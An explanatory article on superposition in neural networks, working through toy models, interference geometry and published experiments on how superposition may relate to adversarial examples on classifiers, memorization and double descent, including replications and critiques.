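# Superposition as an explanation of adversarial examples, memorization and double descent

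## Superposition, interference and the three puzzles

In machine learning, superposition occurs when a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A network processes an image or a sentence in layers, and each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers, its activations. A layer with 512 activations has 512 dimensions. If each property had its own dimension, the layer could represent 512 properties. Under superposition it represents more because properties share dimensions, so reading one property also picks up a little of the others.

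Superposition is an idea from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that superposition arose in them. They mainly wanted to know why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Their results, and those of a follow-up four months later, also suggested explanations for three puzzles about deep learning that had no obvious connection to what neurons represent.

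### The three puzzles

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network err, without changing the correct answer. With images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Formally, an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, keeping its size within a limit ε. Some attacks limit the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), others the overall length of δ (the ℓ2 norm). The problem persists in newer networks. *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models, which handle images and text together, as highly vulnerable. Part of the puzzle is why such inputs exist and why a perturbation made for one network often causes errors in another trained separately, which is called transfer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) list older explanations, among them the geometry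 of high-dimensional spaces and fragile patterns in the training data, and object that none of these predicts which perturbations will succeed.

Memorization is the storage of particular training examples in a network's weights. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for language models, which is to give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a training passage and check whether it produces the next 50. Models pass for only some of their training data. Passing does not prove that the model memorized the passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that when the prompt already contains the text, capable models reproduce passages at essentially the same rate whether or not the passages were in their training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025),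 in *How much do language models memorize?*, add that a model can complete a sum correctly without having seen it. They therefore separate what a model retains about its particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that produced the data, which they call generalization.

Another question is how a network stores a single example. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) call it extremely inefficient to devote one neuron to each memorized passage, as in a lookup table. They suspected that networks store examples in a more compressed form.

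Double descent concerns test error, the error on examples that the network did not train on. Classically, test error is expected to follow a U-shaped curve as a model grows. It first falls, because the model captures more of the structure in the data, and then rises, because the model starts to fit chance patterns in its training set. In double descent, the error later falls a second time. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak where the model can just barely fit its training data. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) distinguishes double descent in model size from double descent in training time. Double descent can also occur as the dataset grows, so that adding training data makes the model worse over some range.

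Double descent does not require deep or large networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to about three decades before its rediscovery in 2019 and demonstrates it in a linear model. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models, possibly because common training practices such as early stopping suppress it.

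### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents: a curve at a certain place in an image, or the fact that a sentence is in French. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and worked with the idea that a feature is any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, while admitting that this is slightly circular. In practice researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. If feature i has the direction v_i and the value a_i on some input, then the activations are a weighted sum of directions:

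h = Σ_i a_i v_i

This assumption does not hold for everything a network represents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions language models that represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network in superposition uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must therefore overlap, but the definition also requires that the features can still be read back with tolerable accuracy. Without this second condition, any network that compressed its input into a small space would qualify, however much information it lost.

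Superposition also differs from polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated features. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie along the axes of a plane and are both rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere with each other. Neurons with mixed responses are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

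Interference is the unwanted change in the readout of one feature caused by another feature whose direction overlaps with it. To read feature j, one projects the activations onto its direction. For directions of length one this gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The first term is the feature's own value. The sum is the interference. Every other active feature contributes its value multiplied by its overlap with direction j, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions when both have length one. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of zero, so they contribute nothing. Contributions can be positive or negative, so they may cancel or add up. The interference depends as much on which features are active together as on the geometry.

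Many ordinary networks meet at least the counting condition because they contain a bottleneck, a layer with fewer dimensions than the number of features or classes that must pass through it. Stevinson and colleagues cite ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that distinguishes 1,000 classes using a final representation of 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from 4,096 dimensions.

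### The ReLU output model

Most of the toy experiments use one small network or a close relative of it. Its input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is by construction one feature. The network squeezes this list into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx,  x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back along its direction, the bias vector b adds an adjustable constant to each readout, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x', and experimenters can give more important features greater weight. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The feature density is 1 − S.

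Without the ReLU, superposition does not reduce the loss. Elhage and colleagues write the loss of the linear version as two competing terms, a benefit for each feature represented and a penalty of (W_j · W_i)² for each overlapping pair. The penalty outweighs the benefit once there are more features than the m dimensions, so the linear model keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU changes the penalty. When only feature i is active, with value 1, the squared error in the output for an inactive feature j is ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)². This is zero if the overlap is negative and the bias is not positive. It is also zero for a small positive overlap if b_j is negative enough to push the sum below zero, so a negative bias suppresses small interference.

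All this applies to inputs with one active feature, and sparsity matters because it makes such inputs typical. The smallest example, from Shi and colleagues, has two features and a single dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. A network that stores one feature and ignores the other has an expected squared error of p. It can instead store them as +1 and −1 along the same line, an arrangement called an antipodal pair. The ReLU then recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, which has probability p², they cancel and the network outputs two zeros, giving a squared error of 2. At p = 0.05, the expected errors are 0.05 for dropping a feature and 0.005 for sharing the dimension. Sharing loses its advantage at p = 0.5. Linear readouts cannot match this because they leave half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the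 features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two hidden dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

### Five features in two dimensions

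The regular pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Number the features 1 to 5 around a circle and give each a direction of length one, 72 degrees from the next. The cosine between neighbours is 0.309, and the cosine between features two places apart (144 degrees) is −0.809. These are the readouts, before any bias or ReLU, when the active features have the value 1:

| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
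|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 (two apart) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readouts and leaves false signals of 0.31 at the two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would remove those too, but it would also cut the true signal to 0.69. Longer directions can make up the loss. If their squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, feature 1 at full strength comes back as exactly 1 and all the others as 0. However, this distorts weak signals. A feature with the value 0.5 comes back as about 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes back as 0. Training has to compromise between removing false signals and preserving weak ones, which is why the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained do not lie exactly on a circle of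 radius one.

Interference is worse when two features are active. If they are neighbours, they reinforce each other and both readouts are 31 percent too high, though the ReLU sets the others to zero. If they are two places apart, they nearly cancel, and the largest readout belongs to feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. The bias makes this worse by removing both true signals but only part of the false one.

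Interference matters more when features are often active together. At a density of 0.05, about 90 percent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. At a density of 0.5, only 16 percent do, so a pentagon would be a poor way to store the features.

Feature dimensionality measures what share of a dimension a feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds up how much all features, including i itself, lie along its direction. In the pentagon the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so D_i = 2/5. The five features together use exactly the two dimensions available. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/2. The corresponding measure for a whole network is features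 per dimension, ‖W‖²_F / m, where ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of W. It is 5/2 for the pentagon with directions of length one, and any value above 1 indicates superposition. No five directions of length one in a plane have a smaller total of squared overlaps than the pentagon's, by a bound that Shi and colleagues review.

### Attack and defence

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method for finding adversarial examples. The attacker computes how the network's loss would respond to a small change in each input number, moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Whenever the accumulated change exceeds the limit ε, a projection (written Π) brings it back to the nearest permitted point. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, one step is

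x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where α is the step size and L the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that it nearly always ended at a similar loss. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better, though it cannot exclude a rare, much worse perturbation somewhere. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack of a given size, is therefore an upper limit when PGD supplies the attack. A better attack could only lower it.

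In adversarial training, the experimenter repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current network and trains it to classify them correctly, often alongside ordinary examples. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as two nested searches. The inner search looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer search looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low. Their best networks reached a robust accuracy of 89 percent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46 percent on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. This finding may be related to superposition, if superposition is a way of economizing on capacity.

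### Known and estimated features

In a toy model, the experimenter puts the features into the data and can read their directions off the columns of the weight matrix W, so Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of their model rather than just a useful way of describing it. The features of a trained image classifier or language model aren't known in advance, and researchers have to estimate them from the activations or the weights.

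The usual tool for finding feature directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that approximates one layer's activations h as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. It computes coefficients z = σ(Uh + b), where σ is a ReLU or a similar function, and then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Dz + c. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to make ĥ close to h, while a penalty or a fixed quota keeps most coefficients at zero. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction. The researcher chooses the number of columns in advance, so it does not measure how many features the original network has.

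Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the candidates are the network's own features. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE can split one feature into several. They also cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Every test of superposition in a trained network therefore relies on a proxy. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use the reconstruction error of SAEs because they expect activations that contain more features to be harder to reconstruct. Stevinson and colleagues avoid estimation by looking only at a classifier's last layer, where the weights contain one known direction for each class. Those directions are exact, but this approach uses classes as a proxy for features and does not measure what the earlier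 layers represent.

Researchers have used these tools to test one claim about each puzzle. Elhage and colleagues found a link between a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples and the number of features it represents per dimension. Gorton and Lewis build on this link to argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one, because an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once until their combined interference changes the output. Henighan and colleagues propose that networks memorize by storing single training examples in superposition as "data-point features", while networks that generalize store "generalizing features", which are properties that many examples share. They also propose that double descent occurs as a network shifts from storing data points to storing generalizing features.

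## The 2022 toy model that linked superposition to adversarial examples

An attacker can choose inputs that produce far more interference than ordinary inputs do. Elhage and colleagues tested how much this matters in the ReLU output model.

### The attack and the result

The model computes output i by taking a weighted sum of all the inputs, with row i of the matrix WᵀW as the weights, then adding a bias and applying a ReLU. Without superposition, the first row is (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), so the first output depends only on the first input. With superposition, the row is something like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, ...). The small entries are overlaps between feature directions, and each one lets an attacker change the first output by changing a different input. More training data would not remove these overlaps, because when features are sparse, even a model fitted to unlimited data does best by using superposition.

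Elhage and colleagues limited the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of one tenth of the average input norm. They first searched for attacks by following gradients, which worked badly on very sparse data. There the ReLUs output zero about 99 percent of the time, and a tiny change in the input usually leaves them at zero. The gradient is then zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow, even if a larger step would do damage. This problem, known as gradient masking, would have made the models trained on the sparsest data, which have the most superposition, seem more robust than they were.

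They therefore computed the attacks from the weights. For a given length ε, the perturbation that shifts readout i the most points along row i of WᵀW:

δ_i = ε (WᵀW)_i / ‖(WᵀW)_i‖

They built one such perturbation for each feature and kept the one that most harmed the model's performance. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose sharply to more than three times that of a model without superposition. When plotted against sparsity, vulnerability followed almost the same curve as the number of features per dimension.

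This attack is optimal against a single output, but Gorton and Lewis point out that it can be far from the best way to raise the squared error summed over all outputs. In 2025 they repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, which adds a little noise and then takes one gradient step, and vulnerability again rose with superposition. They also note that any comparison of this kind is complicated because changing the sparsity changes the inputs on which the models are compared. They expect this to work against the trend, since sparse inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for a perturbation to pass through.

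### Why vulnerability should track features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues report the match as an observation, but a short calculation shows why we should expect it. For now, we ignore the ReLU and assume that every stored feature has a direction of length one. A perturbation δ changes readout i by the dot product of δ with the vector WᵀW_i. A perturbation of length ε causes the largest change, ε‖WᵀW_i‖, when it is parallel to that vector.

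The entries of WᵀW_i are the overlaps W_j · W_i, and its squared length is their sum of squares, Σ_j (W_i · W_j)². For directions of length one, this is exactly the denominator of the feature dimensionality D_i, and the numerator is 1. Therefore ‖WᵀW_i‖² = 1/D_i, and

largest shift in readout i = ε/√D_i

An attacker can cause a squared error of ε²/D_i in that readout. If k stored features share m dimensions evenly, each has D = m/k, so 1/D equals k/m, the number of features per dimension. If they share the dimensions unevenly, the average of 1/D_i can only be higher, because the squared overlaps of k unit vectors in m dimensions sum to at least k²/m. The number of features per dimension is therefore a lower limit on the average vulnerability of a readout. By this calculation, a threefold rise requires about three features per dimension.

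The table applies the formula to perpendicular features and to four shapes that Elhage and colleagues found in a model with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. The last column is the sum of the squared shifts in all the readouts, still without a ReLU.

| Arrangement | D | Features per dimension | Largest shift in one readout | Square of that shift | Total squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
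| Perpendicular | 1 | 1 | ε | ε² | ε² |
| Tetrahedron (4 features in 3 dimensions) | 3/4 | 1.33 | 1.15ε | 1.33ε² | 1.78ε² |
| Triangle (3 in 2) | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.22ε | 1.5ε² | 2.25ε² |
| Antipodal pair (2 in 1) | 1/2 | 2 | 1.41ε | 2ε² | 4ε² |
| Pentagon (5 in 2) | 2/5 | 2.5 | 1.58ε | 2.5ε² | 6.25ε² |

With perpendicular features, an attacker can raise readout 1 only by raising input 1, and a change of ε shifts the readout by ε. In the pentagon, the best attack spreads the same budget over all five inputs. It raises input 1 by 0.63ε and its two neighbours by 0.20ε each, and lowers the two opposite inputs by 0.51ε each. Together, these changes raise readout 1 by 1.58ε.

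By changing only the other four inputs, an attacker can shift readout 1 by up to ε√(1/D − 1), which is 1.22ε in the pentagon and would be zero if the features were perpendicular. This part of the vulnerability comes entirely from interference, and it doesn't require any large overlap. If a feature overlaps with 100 others by only 0.1 each, the squared overlaps add up to 1, so D = 1/2, and an attacker can shift the feature's readout by ε while changing each of the other 100 inputs by only 0.1ε.

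### What the ReLU and the bias change

The calculation above concerns a single readout, whereas the model's loss covers all of them. In the arrangements in the table, the total squared shift grows as the square of the number of features per dimension. Without the ReLU, total error would therefore rise faster than features per dimension, but the ReLU removes part of the shift. When only feature 1 is active in the pentagon and the bias is zero, the readouts of the two opposite features are far enough below zero that a small attack leaves them negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The remaining squared shift is about 3ε² instead of 6.25ε². How closely total error follows features per dimension thus depends on how much of the shift the ReLU removes, so the algebra alone does not guarantee the match that Elhage and colleagues observed.

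The negative bias that suppresses small interference also protects inactive features from small perturbations. It does not protect active features, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the size of a shift. Active features become more exposed, since the model lengthens their directions to make up for the bias. The largest shift is ε‖W_i‖²/√D_i for directions of any length. In the lengthened pentagon (squared length 1.45), an attacker can shift an active readout by 2.29ε, compared with 1.58ε at unit length.

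The best attack may also use inputs that never occur in the data. Features in the toy data lie between 0 and 1, so lowering an inactive feature makes it negative. If the attacker had to stay within that range and only feature 1 were active, the attack could raise readout 1 of the pentagon by at most 1.09ε, hardly more than with perpendicular features. The rest of the pentagon's extra vulnerability requires either negative inputs or active features that the attacker can lower.

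The measured rise also depends on the target output. If the target is the original input, a model with perpendicular features already has a squared error of ε², because it copies the perturbation. The same model has zero error if the target is the perturbed input, which makes the error ratio infinite for any model whose superposition causes error. A ratio of about three therefore makes sense only if the target is the original input or the baseline model has some interference.

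### Adversarial training and the authors' caution

If superposition makes a model vulnerable, training the model to resist attacks might reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly, attacking one randomly chosen feature at a time with the analytic perturbation to save computation. Superposition fell, but removing it completely took perturbations with 80 percent of the input's norm, which is no longer a small change and is eight times the size they had used to measure vulnerability. They called the result unsatisfying and suggested that stronger attacks might do better, but adversarial training was complicated and took a lot of computation, so they turned to other ways of reducing superposition.

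"Toy Models of Superposition" made no firm claim about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since compelling theories already existed that did not involve it. It did describe two predictions that a "superposition maximalist" could make. Robust networks should perform worse on ordinary inputs, because without superposition they represent fewer features, and they should be easier to interpret. Both predictions agreed with earlier findings about adversarially trained networks, so they were not new tests of the idea.

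Explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks requires a further assumption, that separately trained networks make the same features overlap. The toy models offer some support for this. When Elhage and colleagues trained several models on features that never occurred together, the models tended to store those features in opposite directions. If the statistics of the data determine which features overlap, two networks trained on similar data should have similar weaknesses.

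Several outside researchers replicated other parts of the paper, including the basic demonstration of superposition and the geometric shapes, but none of the replications published alongside it lists the adversarial experiment. The authors included the link to adversarial examples among the findings likely to carry over to real networks, but qualified it with "perhaps".

### An explanation that does not need superposition

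*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known older explanation, which is that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier researchers had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Consider a model that scores an image by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can raise the score by adding ε to pixels with positive weights and subtracting ε from those with negative weights. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is w̄, the score rises by ε · w̄ · n. For fixed ε and w̄, this increase grows with the number of pixels, so in a large image, many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

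Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers often build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that an attack designed for a linear model would also work on a deep one. Their fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss in place of the weights and takes a single step of size ε, while PGD repeats this kind of step. On MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a maxout network (a deep network with piecewise-linear units) misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

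Their simplest model, a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6 percent on ordinary images and 99 percent on attacked ones. This model computes a single number from the whole image. It has no second feature that could interfere with the first, so superposition cannot explain its errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so share its weak directions. To test this, they attacked the maxout network and passed the resulting images to two simpler models. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. The figure was 54.3 percent for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear. The researchers acknowledged that linearity does not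 account for every shared mistake.

A later test cast doubt on the strict version of the idea. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and the strict version requires an image and its adversarial counterpart to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a network is more nonlinear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes exact linearity between the two images, but many small effects could still add up roughly as they would in a linear model.

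In the toy model, the linear explanation of adversarial examples is compatible with superposition. The ε/√D_i formula is itself a linear calculation, and superposition matters because it adds nonzero weights to the row that produces each output. The effect is larger when the attacker's limit applies to each input separately, as in the fast gradient sign method. The largest shift in an output is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights in its row, which is 3.24ε in the pentagon and ε with perpendicular features.

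Each input to the toy model is a complete feature, so without superposition each output depends on one input, and an attacker gains nothing from having many inputs to change. In an image classifier, even a feature with its own dimension depends on many pixels, so an attacker can add up small changes across those pixels without superposition. The toy experiment therefore can't show how much of an image classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition.

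### Objections to the experiment

Critics have objected that the experiment shows only a correlation. A network that learns more features might be easier to attack because it gives the attacker more features to exploit. For the toy model, the calculation above answers part of this objection. If all features are perpendicular, an attack can shift any one readout by at most ε, however many features there are. But Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity, which changes the data as well as the amount of superposition. The objection is stronger for real networks, because a network that learns more features may also learn more fragile ones, which help predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation.

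Another objection is that "features per dimension" depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling all the weights in a layer multiplies this measure by four, but leaves every classification unchanged in a ReLU classifier without biases. In the toy model, such rescaling would affect the loss, because W also reconstructs the input and the squared error penalizes outputs of the wrong size. Feature dimensionality also avoids the problem, since scaling all the weights changes its numerator and denominator by the same factor. The critic who raised the objection accepted the clarification about the toy model, but the objection still applies to using features per dimension as a measure for ordinary classifiers.

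The same critic asked how the weights were initialized, because standard software scales initial weights according to a layer's width. That scaling would matter most when comparing models of different widths, but the reported rise follows sparsity, which does not by itself change the initial weights.

The objection the critic considered most important comes from larger networks. If narrow layers force more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size and performance. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite. The researchers varied how they divided a fixed amount of computation between depth and width, and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robustness improved as they shifted the balance towards depth, and peaked when depth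 made up about 70 percent of their combined measure of depth and width.

A defender of the superposition explanation replied that this prediction does not follow from it. If two networks learn the same features with the same total number of neurons, there is no obvious reason for the deeper one to have more superposition. The critic answered that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide one if both represent the same amount of information about an input. This is true of individual layers, but applying it to the two networks assumes that each layer of the deep network carries as much information as each layer of the shallow one, which neither side had measured.

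The experiment is also a poor match for the argument. Huang and colleagues equalized the networks' computation, not their number of parameters. They also trained every network adversarially, so their results show how well networks of different shapes learn to resist attacks, not how vulnerable they are after ordinary training. If adversarial training reduces superposition, as it did in the toy model, the narrow networks may not have kept the extra superposition that the argument assumes. Robustness fell rapidly beyond the 70 percent mark, as expected if very narrow layers were harmful, but a general shortage of capacity could have the same effect.

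Whether narrower layers make a network more vulnerable also seems to depend on where they are. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes adversarially trained networks with three successive stages of layers. Narrowing the first two stages reduced robustness, while narrowing the last could improve it, until that stage became too narrow to learn properly.

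## A toy classifier whose attacks can be predicted

In the 2022 toy model, an attack could only increase a reconstruction error. Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier instead, so that an attack either changes the predicted class or fails. They describe it in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) and in a revision presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Some figures differ between the two versions.

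### The task

The network receives a list of numbers divided into k groups, one for each class. Every number counts as evidence for its class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The numbers follow the same sparse distribution as in the earlier toy models. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions and then computes one score per class:

h = W_e x,  z = W_d h

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The main version has no ReLU and no biases, so the scores are a linear function of the input. Stevinson and colleagues checked their findings on a second version that has both.

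The bottleneck works only if the inputs are sparse. With ten classes, three numbers per class and two hidden dimensions, the network classified 22 percent of inputs correctly when every number was nonzero, and 95 percent when only 2 percent of the numbers were nonzero.

Researchers who perturb photographs to fool a classifier usually have to assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. In this task, researchers can check that assumption by adding up the groups again after the attack. Stevinson and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the predicted class changes and the correct class does not.

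### The best perturbation

Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class a to class b. Let w_a and w_b be the rows of W_d that compute the two scores. The attacker has to raise the margin z_b − z_a, which equals (w_b − w_a)ᵀW_e x. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes this margin by

gᵀδ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀδ is at most ‖g‖‖δ‖, and it reaches that limit only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation of length ε is therefore εg/‖g‖, and it raises the margin by ε‖g‖. This is the paper's Proposition 1.

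In the trained networks, the decoder was the transpose of the encoder, and all the numbers in a group shared one direction. If v_i is the direction of class i, the best attack from class a to class b changes the evidence for class i in proportion to v_i · (v_b − v_a). When the directions are perpendicular and equal in length, the attack lowers the evidence for a, raises it for b, and leaves the other classes unchanged. The evidence for other classes also changes when the directions overlap.

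In the regular pentagon, the other classes can account for most of the perturbation. There are five classes with one input number each, and the attack moves an input from class 1 to its neighbour, class 2. The best perturbation changes the five numbers in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. Nearly three quarters of its squared length is in classes 3 and 5, which are neither the source nor the target of the attack. The perturbation looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't know the directions.

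For an input with a 1 for class 1 and zeros elsewhere, a perturbation of length 0.37 makes the scores of classes 1 and 2 equal. This makes one of the input's numbers negative, but an attacker who must keep them all between 0 and 1 needs only a slightly longer perturbation, of length 0.47, which gives (0.78, 0.22, 0.35, 0, 0). Any further step in the same direction makes the network choose class 2, even though class 1 still has by far the most evidence. With perpendicular directions, the scores become equal only at a length of 0.71. The evidence for the two classes is also equal there, so the attacker cannot change the prediction without changing the correct answer.

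### Why the match with PGD proves little

Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on trained networks and compared each successful perturbation with the one that Proposition 1 gives for the same pair of classes. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Random perturbations of the same length averaged 0.00.

Anyone who knows the weights can therefore predict the attacks. But Proposition 1 holds for every linear classifier, with or without superposition. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a different attack method, had already derived the smallest perturbation that changes a multiclass linear classifier's decision. That perturbation points in the same direction.

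A close match is also nearly inevitable. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which in this network is a sum of the vectors g for all the rival classes, each weighted by the probability the network assigns to that class. Once one rival's probability is much larger than the others', PGD moves along that rival's g. With more classes, more rivals contribute to the sum, which may be why the similarity was lowest with 90 classes.

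An independent replication in 2026 found a similarity of 1.00 in all three settings. The replicators think theirs was higher because they let PGD continue to the best perturbation it could find, whereas the original stopped at the first change of class. They also showed that zero is too low a baseline, because any perturbation that moves an input from a to b must have some component along g. Random perturbations that succeeded had a similarity to the best attack of 0.64 with 6 classes, 0.43 with 30 and 0.21 with 90, all far below PGD's.

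The replicators then attacked networks with as many dimensions as classes. Those perturbations also matched the formula in Proposition 1 but did not change the prediction, so a match is not evidence of superposition. The case for superposition depends on experiments that change how the directions overlap and measure whether attacks succeed.

### Removing the overlap

When m = k, the network can give every class its own dimension. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack on such a network in 1,000 attempts, at any of the perturbation sizes they tested. If the directions are perpendicular and equally long, each score is proportional to the sum of its group. The network then applies the correct rule exactly, so any perturbation that changes the prediction also changes the correct class.

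They also held m fixed and increased the number of classes. The table gives the robust accuracy in percent, with the replication's results alongside.

| Classes per dimension (k/m) | m = 2, original | m = 2, replication | m = 5, original | m = 5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

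The replication confirms the trend, although figures differ by up to 19 percentage points. The replicators trained their networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and they believe this is why their networks with two dimensions were more robust. Their attack was also stronger because it used random starting points, larger steps and five restarts, which the paper describes but the released code lacked. The attack seems to have mattered most with ten classes in five dimensions, where robust accuracy was 97.0 percent with the released code and 70.5 percent in the replication.

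Three of the four figures in the first row are below 100 percent, which seems to contradict the 1,000 failed attacks. Both results are possible if training left the directions in some networks slightly off perpendicular or slightly unequal in length. The decision boundary would then be slightly off from the correct one, and an attacker could push inputs into the gap between them. Longer training in the replication did raise robust accuracy at m = 2 to 100 percent, and the 2025 version of the paper also reports 100 percent there. With m = 5 there are ten pairs of classes instead of one, so there are more boundaries that could be slightly wrong. This explanation is inferred from the figures, and testing it directly would require measuring the directions in the networks that failed.

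Attacks that also change the correct class are a less likely cause. Some inputs always lie close to a tie between two classes, so no network could reach 100 percent if such attacks counted against it. In the 2025 version, networks with four classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 88.1 percent when the perturbation limit was 0.1, and 99.4 percent when it was 0.5. The networks cannot have been more robust at the larger limit, because it also permits every attack allowed at the smaller one. Many of the larger perturbations probably changed the correct class too and therefore did not count as successes.

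Shi and colleagues point out that the m = k experiment changes the width of the bottleneck relative to the number of classes, so it does not compare overlapping with perpendicular directions at the same width and number of classes. No experiment could make that comparison once there are more classes than dimensions. Holding m fixed and adding classes changes the task instead, but more classes alone would not create adversarial examples, because a network with perpendicular directions and enough dimensions has none, however many classes there are.

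Comparisons within a single network avoid both problems. The replicators attacked every ordered pair of classes and found that attacks succeeded more often between classes with more interference. Stevinson and colleagues kept one class perpendicular to all the others during training, and attacks between the other classes then left its inputs unchanged. Proposition 1 already implies this second result, so the experiment is mainly a check that PGD behaves as expected.

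### When overlap does no harm

Having more classes than dimensions does not by itself create adversarial examples in this task. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise cosines of −0.5. The score of class 1 is the sum of its own group minus half the sums of the other two, which equals 1.5 times its own sum minus half the total. Half the total is subtracted from every class's score, so the scores keep the correct order and the network makes no mistakes.

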